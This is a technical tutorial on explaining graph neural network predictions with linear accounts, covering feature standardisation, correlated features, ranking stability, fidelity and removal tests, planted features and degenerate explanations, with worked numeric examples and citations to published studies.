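With a penalty on large weights, rescaling a feature changes the predictions too. Ridge regression on a single feature x gives the weight Σxy/(Σx² + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If both sums and λ equal 1, the weight is 0.5. Multiplying x by 10 changes the weight to 10/101, or about 0.099, which is 0.99 per original unit, nearly double the feature's previous effect.

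Dividing each column by its standard deviation before fitting removes this dependence. Each weight is then the change in the logit when its feature rises by one standard deviation. If the fit has no penalty, multiplying the original weight by the feature's standard deviation gives the same number. The averaged features in the four-node network have standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.41, so their standardised weights are 0.08 and 0.38.

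Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation can change which features rank highest. scikit-learn's guide fits a linear model of wages to a survey of 534 people. Union membership, which can only be 0 or 1, has the largest raw weight. After the multiplication, age, experience and education rank highest, because their values span many years.

On a graph, one should standardise features after averaging, since averaging shrinks some more than others. In a ring of six nodes, two rounds of averaging leave the smooth pattern (2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1) with 4/9 of its original spread and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) with only 1/9. If two features with these patterns started with equal spread, their spreads would then differ by a factor of four. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026), in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, found that classifiers on averaged features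 benefited from normalisation, because the features' scale can vary widely from hop to hop.

Standardising also lowers the rank of rare features. A word that appears in 1% of papers has a standard deviation of 0.10 before averaging, while one that appears in 30% has 0.46. If both have the same raw weight, the common word ranks higher after standardisation. Standardised weights are therefore suited to finding the words that account for most of the variation in predictions across the graph, while raw weights are better for finding the words that have the largest effect when they occur, provided all the features are 0 or 1.

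### Choosing a class contrast

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so a word's weight for one class is meaningful only relative to its weights for the other classes. The table gives invented weights for two words and three classes.

| Word | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 1 minus class 2 | Class 1 minus class 3 | Class 1 minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
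| B | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Word A has a larger weight than word B for class 1, but word B is better at separating class 1 from class 2. Word A is better at separating class 1 from class 3, and the two words tie when class 1 is compared with the average of all three classes. These rankings are all correct because they measure different things.

The runner-up class is a natural comparison for a single prediction. To describe a class in general, one can subtract the average weights over all classes from that class's weights. Cora's seven classes make 21 pairs, so anyone reporting a ranking should state which contrast it uses.

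### When to rank by weight and when by contribution

Standardised weights describe the whole model and can show, for example, which words a classifier associates with a class. Contributions explain the prediction for a particular node, because they also reflect the feature values in its neighbourhood.

The size of a contribution depends on the baseline. Measuring from zero shows what makes up the logit. At node 1, feature 2 contributes 2.49 to the surrogate's logit of 3.08. Measuring from an average node instead shows why node 1's logit differs from other nodes' logits. On this baseline, feature 2 lowers the logit by 0.31, because its averaged value at node 1 is 2.67 and its mean over the four nodes is 3, while feature 1 raises the logit by 0.15. SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, uses the average baseline for a linear model if it treats the features as independent.

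One way to rank features over many nodes is to average their absolute contributions. With an average baseline, signed contributions can't rank features because they sum to zero over the whole graph. In the four-node network, the average absolute contributions are 0.07 for feature 1 and 0.31 for feature 2, close to the standardised weights of 0.08 and 0.38. When every node has the same weights, the two methods usually rank features similarly because both multiply the weight by a measure of the feature's spread.

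The local linear map has different weights at each node, so one has to compute each feature's contribution at every node before averaging. In the four-node network, feature 1 contributes 0.67 at nodes 1, 2 and 4 and nothing at node 3. Feature 2 contributes between 2.33 and 3.67, depending on the node. The averages are 0.50 and 2.75, which add up to the average logit of 3.25. One can also average over a chosen group, such as the nodes that the network misclassifies, to look for features that lead to its errors.

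### Duplicated and correlated features

If we add an exact copy of feature 2 to the surrogate and use a small ridge penalty, each copy gets a weight of about 0.47. The predictions barely change, but the feature now looks half as important. With four copies, each weight is about 0.23, and feature 1 ranks first with a weight of 0.29. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* describes the general rule that each of k identical features gets 1/k of the weight one would get alone.

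The lasso instead penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many to zero. If two features are identical, dividing the weight between them in any proportion gives the same predictions and the same penalty, as long as neither share is negative. The software may therefore keep either copy and drop the other. *eNetXplorer*, a paper on a statistical software package, warns that the lasso can choose arbitrarily among correlated features, so a zero weight is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. The elastic net combines the two penalties, and *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* notes that it tends to give highly correlated features similar weights.

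No penalty can show which of two identical features matters, because the data don't contain that information. It is better to group nearly identical features and report the group's total contribution, which stays the same however the model divides the weight among them.

Averaging over neighbours can make distinct features nearly identical. Suppose three papers all cite one another, and one word appears only in the first paper and another only in the second. After one round of averaging, both words have the value 1/3 at all three papers. One should therefore look for correlated groups among the averaged features as well as the raw ones.

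Features that are correlated but not identical can have weights with surprising signs. In the wage survey, people with more experience tend to be older, and the model gives age a negative weight even though wages rise with age overall. The weight describes the effect of age with experience and education held fixed. Experience in this survey appears to be essentially age minus years of education minus six, so hardly any two people could differ in age alone.

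*GraphVar 2.0* (2018), a toolbox for studying connections in the brain, scores each feature by its correlation with the model's predictions on held-out data instead of reading its weight directly. On the four-node network, feature 1 has a weight of +0.29 but a correlation of −0.27 with the surrogate's predictions. The correlation is negative because feature 1 is highest at node 1, where feature 2 is low. The correlation is the right measure for finding which features accompany high predictions, but the weight is the right one for understanding what the surrogate computes.

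### A node's own features and its neighbours' features

A weight on S^K X multiplies a feature's average over a neighbourhood, so it does not measure the effect of a node's own feature alone. On the ring, a node's own features get only 3/9 of the weight in that average, so raising feature 2 by 1 at node 1 alone would raise the surrogate's logit there by 0.31. The logit would rise by the full 0.93 if the feature rose by 1 at every node.

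A node's own share also depends on its number of neighbours. If every node has d neighbours, two rounds of averaging give a node's own features a coefficient of 1/(d+1), which is a tenth when d is nine.

The node's own part of a feature's contribution is its value for that feature multiplied by the feature's weight and the node's diagonal entry in S^K. The rest comes from other nodes.

| Node | Feature 1, own | Feature 1, others | Feature 2, own | Feature 2, others | Surrogate's logit |
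|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 2.49 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 1.87 | 3.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.39 | 2.80 | 0.62 | 3.81 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 2.49 | 2.88 |

Feature 2 ranks first at every node, but at nodes 1 and 4 all of its contribution comes from other nodes. An explanation of node 1's prediction that named only "feature 2" would puzzle anyone who saw that feature 2 is zero at node 1.

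This split accounts for the surrogate's logits, but it can't show whether the original network treats a node's own features differently from its neighbours' features, because S² fixes the proportions in advance. Testing that requires fitting separate weights to X and to an average over the neighbours that excludes the node itself.

If the two blocks are X and SX, their weights must be converted to separate the effect of a node's own features from that of its neighbours' features, because SX includes both. On the ring, SX is one third of the node's own value plus two thirds of its neighbours' average. Suppose a feature has a weight of −1 on X and 3 on SX. The node's own value then has an effect of −1 + 3/3 = 0, because the negative weight on X cancels the self-loop's contribution, and the neighbours' average has an effect of 3 × 2/3 = 2.

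Leaving out self-loops doesn't fully solve the problem beyond one hop. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz average features over a node's neighbours, excluding the node itself, and repeat this step for each hop. On the ring, the average at hop 2 would give half its weight to the node's own features, because the node is included in both neighbours' averages.

### Why the split between hops is unstable

Sun and colleagues showed that later hops become nearly collinear, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate. For two standardised columns with a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of each weight is larger than it would be without the correlation by a factor of √(1/(1 − 0.98²)), or about five. The standard error of the sum of the two weights is about the same as that of one uncorrelated weight. The data therefore determine how much a feature matters over the two hops together much more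 precisely than how much it matters at either hop.

It is sensible to rank features by their total effect over all hops, and to report how that effect is divided among hops only if the division stays similar when the model is refitted to different samples. A large positive weight at one hop followed by a large negative weight at the next is a typical sign of collinearity, though it may also reflect a real contrast between near and distant nodes.

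### Measuring the uncertainty of a ranking

The bootstrap is a simple way to see whether a ranking depends on a few nodes. One draws a sample of labelled nodes with replacement, as large as the original, then refits the model and ranks the features again, repeating this several hundred times. The averaged features S^K X don't need to be recomputed, because they don't depend on the labels. If labels are scarce, as with Cora's 20 papers per class, one should draw separately within each class.

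The refits give an interval for each weight and the proportion of refits in which each feature ranks in, say, the top ten. Nearly identical features also need a proportion for the group, because the lasso might select each of two similar words in half the refits. Both words would then look unreliable, even though one or the other appears every time.

These intervals are often too narrow on graphs, because linked nodes share much of their averaged features and so aren't independent. Drawing whole clusters of linked nodes instead of single nodes helps. In medical data with several measurements per patient, it is better to draw patients than measurements.

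The four-node network is too small for a bootstrap, but leaving out one node at a time shows how fragile its ranking is.

| Node left out of the fit | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.93 |

Without node 1, the order reverses. Feature 1 has the same averaged value, 1.33, at the other three nodes, so it acts as the missing intercept in the regression. Its weight of 1.00 therefore doesn't measure how the logit responds to feature 1. Subtracting each column's mean and including an intercept would have exposed the problem, because a constant column becomes zero.

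The scikit-learn example refitted the wage survey model 25 times on different parts of the data. The weights of age and experience varied widely, and whenever one was positive the other was negative. With age dropped from the model, the weight of experience varied much less.

The ranking can also depend on the penalty. With standardised, uncorrelated columns, ridge regression shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. The order of correlated columns can change as the penalty grows, so the rankings are worth comparing at several penalties that give similar validation accuracy.

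Stability across random seeds is informative only for some models. SGC with a ridge penalty gives the same ranking with every seed, however noisy the labels, but a GNN's ranking may change. To support a claim about the data, one should therefore retrain the GNN with several seeds and repeat the whole analysis for each. Other seeds are irrelevant if the claim is about one network already in use, because only the uncertainty in fitting the surrogate matters then.

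Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz recommend judging feature importance across a set of models that perform about equally well, preferably simple ones. A feature that ranks highly in all of them is more likely to reflect the data than one that ranks highly in a single model.

Testing a long list of features also produces false discoveries. If no word in Cora were related to a class, testing all 1,433 at the 5% level would still flag about 72. *GraphVar 2.0* offers two standard corrections, Bonferroni and the false discovery rate.

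### Rankings in published work

In *GraphAware*, Walke, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) use fixed, untrained functions to combine neighbours' features, then pass the results to standard classifiers and explain those with SHAP. They report accuracy competitive with graph attention networks and recommend using the explanations to analyse errors. The design is close to SGC, except that the classifier need not be linear. High accuracy makes such a model worth explaining, but the ranking of its features still needs to be checked separately.

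*Edges are all you need* (Walke, Steinbach and colleagues, 2025), an earlier medical study, shows how much feature rankings can differ between models. Its eight models predicted sepsis from age, sex and five blood values, and two of them were GNNs that linked patients' blood counts by similarity. To measure a feature's importance, the researchers set it to a range of values, recorded the average prediction at each, and took the variance of those averages.

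White blood cell count ranked first in six of the models, but not in logistic regression or one of the GNNs. The four models based on decision trees made almost no use of haemoglobin, while the other four predicted more sepsis when it was low. These differences aren't just the result of some models being worse, since the random forest and the best GNN had similar ROC-AUCs on the same test set (0.870 and 0.875).

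Logistic regression may also have understated the effect of white blood cells. In most models, the predicted risk was lowest at about 4 to 8 billion cells per litre. Logistic regression gives the cell count a single weight, so the predicted risk must either rise or fall throughout the range. Plotting predictions against a feature, as this study did, can reveal a curve that a linear ranking would miss.

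The study also added up to 100 columns of random numbers to the data. This lowered the GNN's ROC-AUC by as much as 0.08 and logistic regression's by less than 0.02. The test measured the models' accuracy rather than their rankings, but the random columns could also be used to check the rankings. If a real feature ranks below them, there is little evidence that it matters.

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz produced rankings by feature and hop. They gave an MLP each node's own features and fixed summaries of its neighbourhood, then applied SHAP. On Minesweeper, the most important input was the share of neighbouring cells that have no bombs next to them. A cell with even one such neighbour can't contain a bomb. A cell with none might contain one, but its neighbours could instead be next to bombs further away. The ranking therefore helps explain the model's errors as well as its correct predictions.

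On PubMed, one word ranked first at hops 1 and 2 and second among the papers' own words. The word that ranked first among the papers' own words counted for little at other hops. SGC could not have shown this difference because its shares are the same for every word. However, the version of SHAP used here often assumes that the inputs are independent, and summaries of the same word at successive hops are not. The totals per word are therefore probably more reliable than the split across hops.

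A linear classifier would often have made SHAP unnecessary. Given the same columns, a single linear layer beat the MLP or came within one percentage point of it on 10 of 14 datasets, including PubMed and Minesweeper. It scored 3.5 points lower than the MLP on Roman-empire and 6.6 points lower on Amazon-ratings. Some columns were maximums and minimums over neighbours, so not all of the linear layer's weights would describe averages.

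Two models for diagnosing disease from molecular measurements rank features by the weights in their first layer. *MOTGNN* (2025) adds up the absolute weights from each feature to the hidden units, counting only connections allowed by a graph that links related features. *engGNN* (2026) uses a similar score, summed over two graphs, and standardises the inputs so that the weights are comparable.

Such scores depend only on the first layer's weights. In the four-node network, the hidden units have weights of (1, −1) and (0, 1), so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 2. These scores would be the same even if the second unit had no effect on the output. The scores also have no sign, and in *MOTGNN* a feature with many links has more terms in its sum, so twenty weights of 0.1 give a score of 2.0, while three weights of 0.5 give only 1.5. These rankings may suggest molecules to study, but contributions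 to the logit would be better evidence of what the network uses.

### A feature the model uses and a cause of the outcome

Even a stable ranking that describes the model correctly doesn't identify causes, because a model can base its predictions on a symptom, a consequence of treatment or a stand-in for something nobody measured. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, a study of hospital records, warns that its SHAP values describe the model's behaviour and don't show that a feature causes sepsis.

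In the blood-count study by Walke and colleagues, a graph attention network had a ROC-AUC of 0.890 when each prediction used the same patient's earlier measurements, and 0.957 when it used later ones instead. Blood values from after the diagnosis can therefore be very useful to a model that reviews past cases, but they can't have caused the sepsis.

Neighbours' features raise a similar problem. If a word in cited papers predicts a paper's topic, that is probably because authors cite work on their own topic, and editing the cited papers wouldn't change the citing paper's topic. A causal effect can't be estimated from the weights alone. It requires an experiment, or assumptions about what else influences both the feature and the outcome.

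## Testing whether the linear account is faithful

A feature ranking can be stable and still misdescribe the network. One can check for this error by comparing the linear account with the network's behaviour, first on ordinary data and then on inputs chosen to separate one feature from another.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on held-out nodes | The linear model predicts the network's outputs on similar data | It may rely on different, correlated features |
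| Changing or removing features | The contributions predict how the network responds | Unusual inputs may have caused the response |
| Planting a feature | The method finds a strong feature that the network uses | It may miss weaker or more complicated effects |
| Comparison with random rankings | The order is better than chance | A ranking made without the network may do as well |
| Comparison across seeds | The order doesn't depend on one training run | Every run may give the same wrong order |

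### Agreement on held-out nodes

Researchers can test a surrogate by comparing its predictions with the network's on nodes left out of the fit. The share of nodes on which the two models predict the same class is easy to understand, but it needs a baseline. If the network puts 90% of nodes in one class, a surrogate that always predicts that class will agree with it 90% of the time. The R² between the two models' logit differences also measures whether they agree on how close each decision was. The local linear map and the B-cos map reproduce the network's output by construction, so comparing outputs only checks the code.

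Even perfect agreement doesn't show that a surrogate uses the same features as the network. Take eight papers in four linked pairs, where both papers in a pair have the same values of two features, a and b. Averaging over a pair then changes nothing. The network averages once and computes the logit

2 ReLU(a − 1) − 2 ReLU(a − 2) − 1,

which ignores b.

| Pair | a | b | Network's logit | Surrogate's logit |
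|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fitting a linear surrogate by least squares to one paper from each pair gives 2b − 1. On the four held-out papers, the surrogate matches all of the network's decisions and logits, so R² is 1. Its weight on a is zero, even though a is the only feature the network uses. The network's output jumps between a = 1 and a = 2, and b happens to match that jump better than any linear function of a.

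Setting b alone to zero exposes the error, because it lowers the surrogate's logit from 1 to −1 in pairs 3 and 4 but does not change the network's output. Setting both features to zero would hide the error, because both models would then give −1 everywhere.

The same intervention can repair the surrogate. If we add a copy of each paper with b switched to its other value, record the network's outputs and refit, the weights become 0.8 for a and 0 for b. R² falls to 0.80, but the surrogate now relies on the right feature. The bound that Pereira and colleagues prove for DnX also requires the surrogate to agree with the network on altered inputs.

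### Measuring the effect of removing features

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the usual fidelity measures for subgraphs, and the same formulas work for features. Let p(X) be the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. Let X∖T be the data with a set of features T removed at every node, and X_T the data with only those features kept. Then

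Fid₊ = average of p(X) − p(X∖T)

Fid₋ = average of p(X) − p(X_T)

FidΔ = Fid₊ − Fid₋.

A high Fid₊ means that the prediction depends on the features in T, and a low Fid₋ means that those features alone are enough to produce it. But papers define these measures inconsistently. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) defines Fid₊ as the share of decisions that change. In *GRAFT*, Fid₋ is the accuracy when only the top features are kept, so a high value is good.

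Some studies combine the two measures. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, average each drop in probability over 99 cut-offs for what counts as part of the explanation. They call the results F_com, for removing the explanation, and F_suf, for keeping only the explanation, and combine them as

2(1 − F_suf) F_com / (1 − F_suf + F_com).

In the four-node network, removing feature 2 lowers node 1's probability from 0.953 to 0.881, and keeping only feature 2 gives 0.935. Fid₊ is therefore 0.072 and Fid₋ is 0.018. With these values, the formula gives only 0.13 out of 1, because feature 1 alone also produces a high probability. No decision changes, so the version of Fid₊ that counts changed decisions would be zero.

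Redundancy can bring the faithfulness score to zero. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing one of them doesn't change the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, on some tasks, a minimal explanation that is enough to identify the class scores zero. To be faithful in this sense, an explanation has to include every cause of the prediction. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that an explanation can do well on one faithfulness measure and badly on another.

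A linear account allows a stricter test because it predicts the size of each change. If cₖ is the contribution of feature k to the logit z, the error for a set T is

[z(X) − z(X∖T)] − Σₖ∈T cₖ.

In a linear model this error is zero for every T, and He, Mishne and colleagues prove that it is also zero for any set of links removed from a single layer. For a real network, one can compute the error for many random sets of different sizes and report its typical value.

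The table compares the measured fall in node 1's logit with the falls that three linear accounts predict.

| Features set to zero | Measured fall | ReLUs deleted | Surrogate | Local linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Feature 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Both | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.08 | 3.00 |

The surrogate and the local linear map rank the features correctly, while deleting the ReLUs reverses the order. All three get the sizes wrong, and no other set of contributions could get them all right, because removing each feature alone lowers the logit by amounts that total 1.33, while removing both lowers it by 3.00. The difference of 1.67 arises because each feature can partly replace the other.

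Removal tests can also help to choose between methods. *GRAFT* compares feature rankings from integrated gradients and from gradient times input by keeping only the top 20 features per class. Integrated gradients did at least as well in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. On Cora, integrated gradients scored 0.775 and gradient times input 0.756 for a GCN, but for a GIN the scores were 0.718 and 0.405. Gradients at a single input therefore seem to be a much poorer guide to the effect of large changes in some networks than in others.

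### Inputs unlike the training data

When features are removed, a network's prediction may change because the altered input is strange, not because those features mattered. Zheng and colleagues give the example of MUTAG, where the accepted explanation for a mutagenic molecule is a nitro group with only two links. Keeping only that group gives the network a graph far smaller than any molecule in its training data. Similarly, a paper with only a few of its words left is unlike any real paper.

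Setting features to zero also favours those whose values are usually far from zero, a criticism that *GInX-Eval* (2023) discusses. Zero is a natural choice for a word feature because it means the word is absent, but it makes less sense for a measurement such as blood pressure.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Zheng and colleagues remove random parts of the explanation instead of all of it, which keeps the altered graphs closer to the originals.
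- *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* replaces the features of masked nodes with features shuffled within the same graph, and averages the predictions over ten shuffles. It still treats the scores only as a way to compare methods under the same procedure.
- *GInX-Eval* retrains the network on the altered graphs, so they are no longer unfamiliar.

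Each remedy has a drawback. Shuffling a feature keeps its overall distribution but destroys the similarity between linked nodes, so its averages over neighbours vary unusually little from node to node. Retraining produces a different network. In the eight-paper example, a network retrained without feature a could use feature b instead and classify every paper correctly, which would make feature a look unimportant.

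We also can't always avoid unusual inputs. In that example, b is 1 exactly when a is at least 2, so we have to use inputs that break this pattern to find out which feature the network uses. The best available control is to remove random sets of features of the same size in the same way. If removing them lowers the logit nearly as much as removing the top-ranked features does, we learn little about the ranking.

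### Two ways to remove a link

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish two ways to remove a link. One deletes the link and recomputes the averaging weights. The other sets the message the link carries to zero and leaves the other weights alone. In the four-node network, zeroing the message from node 2 to node 1 leaves node 1's first averaged feature at 2. Deleting the link raises it to 3, because node 1 has one fewer neighbour and its own value gets more weight.

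Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two operations always agree in a GIN, because its sums have no averaging weights to recompute. They built one ranking of links from each operation and tested both rankings with both operations. The result of the comparison depended on the test in 10 of the 11 combinations of dataset and network that used a GCN or a form of graph attention. In nine of these, each ranking did better on the operation used to build it. A method can therefore win a comparison because the test matches the way the method works.

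Setting features to zero in a GCN avoids this problem because S doesn't depend on the features. The problem returns if one removes whole nodes or the network uses attention. An account that freezes the attention weights will usually look better in a test that also freezes them.

### Planting a feature the network should use

On real data, nobody knows in advance which features a network uses. *GRAFT* deals with this by adding an artificial feature that is 1 for 95% of the nodes in a chosen class and for 5% of the other nodes. With 20 labelled papers in each of Cora's seven classes, about 19 papers in the chosen class and about 6 of the other 120 would have the feature. *GRAFT* then trains a new network on the enlarged data, and the explanation should rank the artificial feature near the top for the chosen class.

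To rank features for a whole class, the method picks ten of its nodes that are as different as possible in the network's last hidden layer, computes integrated gradients for each and averages their absolute values. The planted feature ranked first in nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network. It ranked second for a GCN on Actor and third for a GCN on Squirrel, both heterophilic graphs. On Cora, it stayed in the top 20 even when it was 1 for only 60% of the nodes in the chosen class and 40% of the other nodes.

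These results are encouraging, but the test is fairly easy. A list of the most common features in each class would also have found the planted one, as the paper acknowledges. The main results come from a single random seed. The scores are absolute values, so they can't show whether a feature counts for or against a class. On Actor, the planted feature also appeared in the lists for all four other classes.

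The same design can test a linear ranking, with two additions. The first is to check that the retrained network uses the planted feature, by switching that feature off at every node and measuring the change in the logits. If the logits don't change, a low rank for that feature is correct.

The second step is to create a decoy, a column that is as common in the chosen class as the planted feature but that the network never receives. The surrogate is then fitted with both columns available. If it describes the network, it should rank the planted feature high and the decoy low. If the two rank about equally, the surrogate is picking up features that correlate with the class, whether or not the network uses them. Repeating the test with weaker planted features shows how strong an effect must be to show up in the ranking.

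### Random rankings and rankings without the network

A ranking should at least do better than a random one, but He, Mishne and colleagues cite earlier work in which some explainers struggled to beat a random choice of links on certain datasets. *GRAFT* compares its rankings with random ones and with a list of the features with the highest average values in each class. The first three columns of numbers give the score, in per cent, when the network receives only the top 20 features. The last three give the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when those features are masked.

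| Dataset and network | Keep: GRAFT | Keep: frequency | Keep: random | Mask: GRAFT | Mask: frequency | Mask: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 79.3 | 77.3 | 15.3 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 5.2 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 80.6 | 68.3 | 34.4 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 6.5 |
| Coauthor-CS, GraphSAGE | 90.3 | 92.4 | 6.8 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| Amazon-Computers, GraphSAGE | 54.1 | 45.9 | 12.4 | 30.6 | 28.4 | 4.8 |
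| Squirrel, GAT | 35.1 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 6.4 |

The first score is probably an accuracy averaged over the classes, because the random scores are close to what guessing would give, such as one in three on PubMed. The paper instead describes the score as the fraction of the network's accuracy that remains.

Both rankings easily beat the random one, except on Squirrel, where the gap is smaller. The frequency list, which doesn't use the network, is nearly as good as GRAFT on Cora and better on Coauthor-CS. Beating a random ranking therefore shows that the features are informative about the classes, but not that the ranking describes this particular network. A frequency list is a more demanding baseline, and a linear ranking that can't beat it may reflect only the data.

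### Stability across seeds

To measure stability, *GRAFT* retrains each network with five seeds and computes the Jaccard overlap between the resulting lists of 20 features. The average was 0.90 for a GCN on Cora, so two lists typically shared 19 of their 20 features. For a graph attention network on CiteSeer it was 0.11, or about four shared features. Networks trained from different seeds may really use different features, so a low overlap doesn't prove that the explanations are wrong. Removal tests on each network can help settle this.

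High stability doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. For a GIN on Squirrel, the method found the same 20 features every time (an overlap of 1.00), which the paper presents as a strength. But keeping only those features gave a score of 0.200, the same as guessing among five classes, and masking them didn't reduce accuracy, so neither test showed that the network needed them.

### Degenerate explanations

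Some GNNs produce an explanation as part of each prediction. One part of the network, the extractor, selects a small subgraph, and another, the classifier, predicts the label from that subgraph alone. Even so, the subgraph may not be the reason for the prediction.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show why this is wrong. In their example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to read the selected node's colour. Every prediction is correct, but the explanation never includes a red or blue node.

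Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs, including GSAT, can reach the best possible accuracy in this way. They also deliberately trained three designs to give such explanations, and accuracy barely dropped. The table shows the percentage of these explanations that each measure flagged as unfaithful, as a range across the three designs. RFid₋ is a version of Fid₋ that removes random links.

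| Dataset | Fid₋ | Fid₊ | RFid₋ | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 48–49 |
| Digits as graphs | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 94–97 |
| Sentences with added punctuation | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 49–62 |

The usual measures fail because each changes the graph in only one way. Fid₋ keeps only the explanation, so if the explanation is a single green node, the extractor will select that node again. Removing links doesn't help when the label depends only on the number of nodes of each colour.

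Azzolin and colleagues propose the extension sufficiency test (EST), which keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the prediction. For instance, the prediction changes when only the green node and the blue nodes are present. EST checks a limited number of combinations (50 in these experiments), and checking more raised its detection rate to about 65% in one test. It can wrongly reject a faithful explanation if the network's predictions are unreliable on a partial graph. It also can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation that contains everything relevant. One GSAT model passed EST every time because it selected the whole graph as its explanation.

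Degenerate explanations also appeared in ordinary training when the settings encouraged small explanations. One network classified digits with 87% accuracy while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations.

### Can exact contributions fail in the same way?

They can if the weights change from input to input. Suppose a network adds up the colours of a graph's nodes. Let d be the number of blue nodes minus the number of red ones, and g the number of green ones, which is always 1. The network then computes

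ReLU(2d + g) − ReLU(2d − g) − ReLU(g).

With five blue nodes and two red ones, the logit is 7 − 5 − 1 = 1. With two blue and five red, it is 0 − 0 − 1 = −1. The network therefore classifies both graphs correctly.

In the first graph all three units are on, so the slopes for blue and red cancel and the slope for green is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The local linear map assigns the whole logit to the green node in both the first graph, where it is 1, and the second, where it is −1. The contributions sum exactly to the logit with no constant term, but all the credit goes to a node that is the same in every graph. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give the same answer because the network has no biases.

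The test should include low-ranked features, because testing only the top-ranked feature would not reveal the problem. Removing the green node from the first graph lowers the logit from 1 to 0, as its contribution predicts. Removing the five blue nodes lowers it to −1, although their contribution is zero. An equivalent of EST for features would keep the top-ranked ones, remove many subsets of the rest and record the largest change.

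SGC can't fail in this way because its weights are fixed, so a feature that never varies adds the same amount to every logit and can't separate the classes. But an SGC used as a surrogate can still misdescribe another network, as the eight papers showed. B-cos weights vary with the input, so their exact sums don't rule out this failure. The example shows that the failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common in trained networks.

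### How the architecture affects explanations

Good results on one architecture may not carry over to another. Longa and colleagues tested 12 explainers on eight architectures, using six artificial datasets with known patterns. In graph classification, GCN was on average the easiest network to explain and GIN the hardest, measured by both fidelity and agreement with the expected explanation. In node classification, GraphSAGE's explanations agreed best with the expected ones, GIN's had the highest fidelity, and ChebyNet was the hardest to explain.

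Part of the difference may come from the readout. One network used the same layers as the GCN but combined the nodes with a more complicated, nonlinear step, and it was harder to explain. This fits the idea that networks closer to linear are easier to describe. GIN fits it less well, because the version tested was about as simple as a GCN. Longa and colleagues suggest explainers may work better on GCNs because researchers mostly develop them on GCNs. The explainers in the study scored nodes and links, so these results are only indirect evidence about feature rankings.

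The study also found that networks often learn to recognise one class and treat the other as a default. In one task, graphs in the first class contained either a grid or a house-shaped motif, and graphs in the second contained both. Explanations for the second class were much better. For the first class, explanations that matched the expected motif generally had low fidelity, and the high-fidelity ones that Longa and colleagues examined covered part of the motif and part of the surrounding random graph. In a linear account, a default class could appear as a large constant, with no feature contributing much. Reporting fidelity separately for each class is therefore worthwhile.

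### Why overlap with a known rationale measures plausibility

A rationale records what people expect a network to use. In one of Longa and colleagues' datasets, the expected explanation is a three-by-three grid of nodes. The rest of the graph contains no squares, so a network could solve the task by finding a single square. A faithful explanation might then include only four of the nine expected nodes and score badly against the rationale.

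The expected pattern may not be enough to produce the prediction. In another dataset, the class depends on how many star-shaped motifs a graph contains. When Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks only the stars, every network predicted "three or four stars", even for a single star. Adding up the nodes makes the total depend on graph size, so the much smaller graphs may have caused the errors.

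High overlap can be misleading too. Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to output almost exactly the explanations that people expected, even though the predictions also relied on attributes outside those explanations. The high rationale scores of B-cos networks are likewise evidence that their explanations are plausible. Comparing overlap with fidelity is still useful, because a large gap between them suggests that the network has learned something other than the expected pattern.

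### What to report

A short report on a linear account could include the following:

1. The network and its seed, the type of linear account, the class contrast and the baseline for contributions.
2. Agreement on held-out nodes, both in decisions and in logit differences, with the agreement from always choosing the most common class.
3. Predicted and measured changes in the logit for top-ranked, low-ranked and random sets of features, including some features changed one at a time.
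4. The method of removal, and whether averaging or attention weights were recomputed.
5. The rank of a planted feature, its measured effect on the network and the rank of a decoy.
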